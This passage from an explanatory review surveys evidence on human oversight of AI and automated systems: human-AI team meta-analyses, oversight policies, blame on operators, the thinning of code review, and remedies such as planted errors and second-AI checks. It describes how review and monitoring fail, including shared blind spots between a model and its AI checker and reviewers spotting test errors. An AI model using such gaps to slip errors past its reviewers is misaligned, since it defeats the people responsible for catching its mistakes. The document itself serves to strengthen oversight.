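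In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, so the gain in those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creation tasks the AI can fill in routine material while the person supplies the idea. Work can still contain an invented citation even when the average quality score is higher.

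One experiment in the collection shows why it matters who is better at the task. It used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks:

| Share correct | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27 times in 100 on both tasks. With the birds, people who saw its answers were wrong 10 times in 100, so they corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors. With the hotel reviews, they were wrong 31 times in 100, so they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits Bainbridge's argument about supervising a machine that outperforms its supervisor. If the hypothesis is right, human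 review will lower accuracy in more and more tasks as AI improves, unless people change how they review.

The results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or paid online workers. The averages are also weak evidence about rare, catastrophic errors, which are often the reason for having a reviewer.

### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. The studies were almost all new, but the pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

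Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers, though the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. The explanations may have raised scores by persuading people to follow an AI that was usually correct, rather than by helping them catch its errors. Both findings are exploratory, and other differences between the studies could account for them.

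The new analysis is an example of supervised AI research. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Even if a random sample of 30 contained no mistakes, the true error rate could be almost 10%. A model from a different family checked more papers, and its results mostly matched the agents', but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from the two families may make similar errors.

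### Green on policies that people cannot carry out

Governments often require human oversight without evidence that it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. It found that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies nonetheless make faulty systems seem safe enough to adopt.

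Some of his evidence comes from policing and the courts. London police believed that live facial recognition matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode risk-scoring tools' recommendations to release defendants before trial. These overrides weren't necessarily mistakes, because judges must consider more than the score. But judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score, so their discretion added bias.

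Green also criticises a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But COMPAS can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences.

*Humans in the Loop*, by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), describes a case that both supports and complicates this criticism. Michigan used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment-benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and when they didn't reply, the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases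 may have differed, so review may not explain the whole gap. If it does, review removed many errors but still left the system unfit for use. Michigan settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a person in every fraud finding, the kind of remedy Green distrusts.

The claim that people can't oversee these systems is too strong as a general rule. Radiologists in the MASAI trial dismissed most of the AI's false alarms, and Green himself cites a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of a tool's errors. He accepts that better design could improve oversight and says that how much is an open question.

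This doesn't undermine his proposal. Agencies would have to justify each system in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned form of human review works, and the public would have a say in approving it. An agency with effective reviewers could provide that evidence. Green adds that perfect review can't justify a system that would be unjust even if it were accurate, such as one that expands surveillance.

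### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the indirect reading the operators relied on was wrong. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters that set off the accident. Newspapers nonetheless blamed the accident mainly on human error.

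Certification rules can have the same effect. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot counted as working properly as long as it gave the pilots the specified time to take over. If the handover went badly, the rules left only the pilots to blame. In the Uber crash in Arizona, the company's software misidentified the pedestrian. The Volvo's own safety features would probably have stopped the car, but they did not operate while Uber's software was driving. News coverage soon focused on the safety driver.

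Elish's criticism applies where a person lacked the information or power to prevent the harm. It therefore fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado much better than it fits Steven Feldman, who could have looked up his citations in a library. She does not claim that operators are always blamed. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed its software. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before it became widely known.

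*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) extends the criticism to British and EU law, arguing that failures are often outside the human reviewer's control and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat. Exempting reviewers from all responsibility would go too far, because reviewers who risk nothing have less reason to check. Each party could instead be responsible for what it controls: the employer for how much time it allowed, and the reviewer for how that time was used.

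### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what that human is supposed to achieve. They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in the software and add a person to make up for it, as if their strengths would simply add up. But combining them creates new problems, such as the need for the person to stay alert while watching a machine.

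They identify nine roles that a person might play. These are the six most relevant to professional work, with one possible test for each:

| Role | Purpose | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or a poor fit with the individual case | Does review lower the residual error? |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Can the person do so in a realistic drill? |
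| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Can the affected person understand and contest them? |
| Dignitary | Respect the person whom the decision affects | Did someone with power over the outcome hear that person? |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Did the person have real control? |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Is there time to object before the decision takes effect? |

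The other three roles are to stand in for human values or serve as proof that something was done, to link the system to its users, and to preserve jobs.

The best reply to the pooled experiments in this list is that human review has advantages that accuracy scores don't measure. Someone who loses a welfare benefit may reasonably want to explain their circumstances to a person who can change the decision, even if the software makes fewer mistakes on average. A court may need a named official to give reasons.

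Despite these benefits, review can add errors. In the earlier example of a system that was wrong 1% of the time, it added about six per 1,000 decisions. A legislature could accept that in exchange for accountability, but it should do so knowingly. It might also get the same benefit with fewer added errors by giving people a right of appeal instead of requiring someone to approve every output. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already suffered harm and may not know they can complain.

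A signature alone proves that somebody signed, but it doesn't fulfil any of the other roles. Cigna's doctors could hardly have given patients reasons for the denials they signed in batches.

### Twice the output, thinner review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence of what happens to review when AI increases the volume of work. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Programmers submit each code change as a "pull request", which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

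Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. AI did not necessarily cause all of this increase, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46%. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
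|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the volume also tripled. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review. People commented on more pull requests than before, roughly 65 compared with 39, but the total number of pull requests grew much faster.

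The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed fairly stable, and so did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. Neither figure measures how well people reviewed the code. A high merge rate can mean that the code is good or that reviewers approve everything. The revert rate is more informative. A lot of obviously broken code would probably cause more reverts, so the stable rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

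But a revert happens only if someone notices a problem and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. Security holes and hard-to-maintain code may go unnoticed for years. Developers also submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes, a faster rise than for pull requests overall, and He and colleagues can't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. Reverts also include only errors that got past review, so to calculate a catch rate, the company would need to know how many errors reviewers stopped.

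Review time is no better as a measure, because a quick merge may reflect a simple change or a careless reviewer. AI-written pull requests at this company took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in its sample merged faster on average, perhaps because they were narrower.

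The company encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending, so it isn't typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people across 224 organisations reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for much of it.

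### Recording a judgement first

Reviewers can write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions. An employer can also use these initial answers to measure automation bias.

The medical trials show that sticking to an earlier decision, though useful when the AI is wrong, is harmful when it is right. Doctors who committed to a diagnosis first gained less from GPT-4's good advice, and clinicians in Kenya often failed to act fully on sound alerts about decisions they had already made.

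The method also takes time, because reviewers have to do the task themselves. That is feasible for a scan but defeats the purpose of having AI draft a long brief. A lawyer could still list the precedents they expect to see before opening the draft, which would help reveal what the AI left out.

### Splitting the work

People and AI can also handle different cases or different parts of a task, as when software sorts mammograms by risk. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, was too wide to show whether dividing the work helps or hurts. In the larger 2026 analysis, dividing the work was also associated with better results, though the analysis can't show that the division caused the improvement.

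The benefit of splitting cases depends on how well the software recognises the cases it is likely to get wrong. In the earlier example, the system made 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who checked them all left 39.5 errors. If the reviewer spent the same hours on 200 flagged cases, the catch rate might rise from 40% to 70%. With 40 of the 50 errors among the flagged cases, about 24 errors would remain. But if the software flagged cases at random, only 10 errors would be among them and about 45 would remain, more than if the reviewer had checked every case quickly.

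An organisation can find out which situation it is in by having people check a random sample of the unflagged cases. Without that sample, nobody will see the errors the software made with high confidence.

### Planting known errors

Employers could test reviewers by planting known errors in AI output, much as airports test security screeners. The software company, for example, could add defects to some pull requests and count how often reviewers approve them without comment. This measures the catch rate directly, unlike merge and revert rates. The trial in Pakistan used the same principle to measure automation bias in doctors.

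Estimating the catch rate takes a fair number of tests. If a team catches 30 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. The employer should also track how often reviewers change correct outputs, since a team could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

Tests with planted errors are misleading if those errors are easier to spot than real ones, a problem that also limits the traffic-light trial with ChatGPT's advice. The best source of planted errors is a collection of mistakes that the same AI has made. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. A planted error left in a court filing or a patient's record could do harm, so the system has to remove each one automatically. Telling reviewers straight after each test that the error was planted should reduce the loss of trust that Bainbridge feared from artificial failures.

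### Capping the caseload

An employer can limit how many outputs each person reviews. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside their output targets. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. To keep each reviewer's load at its early-2025 level, the company in their study would have needed about twice as many reviewers, or about half as many pull requests.

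A cap makes careful review possible but doesn't ensure it. Pathologists still abandoned some correct answers for the AI's wrong ones when they had no time limit. A reviewer with half the caseload could also approve every case without comment and finish early. Under pressure to deliver, managers may keep to the cap by letting the remaining work skip review, much as the software company turned to automatic approval. And the crew of a missile battery can't cap its caseload, because the enemy decides how many missiles to fire.

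### Checking with a second AI

A second AI can check every output without getting tired, and it could make a large difference if it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose the first model makes 50 errors and the second catches 80% of them, leaving 10. If 25 of the errors come from a misconception both models share, the second may miss all 25. If it still catches 80% of the other 25, 30 errors remain.

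Choosing a model from another company may reduce the overlap without removing it. Agreement between the models can also make the human reviewer less careful, but adding a second model can still leave fewer errors overall. If a human reviewer alone catches 40% of 50 errors, 30 remain. If a second model catches 60% of them and the human then catches only 10% of the rest, 18 remain.

The software company's revert rate could have stayed stable because AI reviewers catch the errors that people no longer look for, but it could equally have stayed stable because nobody notices those errors. To find out which, the company could test its AI reviewer on past mistakes that the coding model made and people later confirmed. Where possible, the second check should also use a source that neither model wrote, such as a database of court decisions, or a program that follows fixed rules, such as Lean for mathematical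 proofs.
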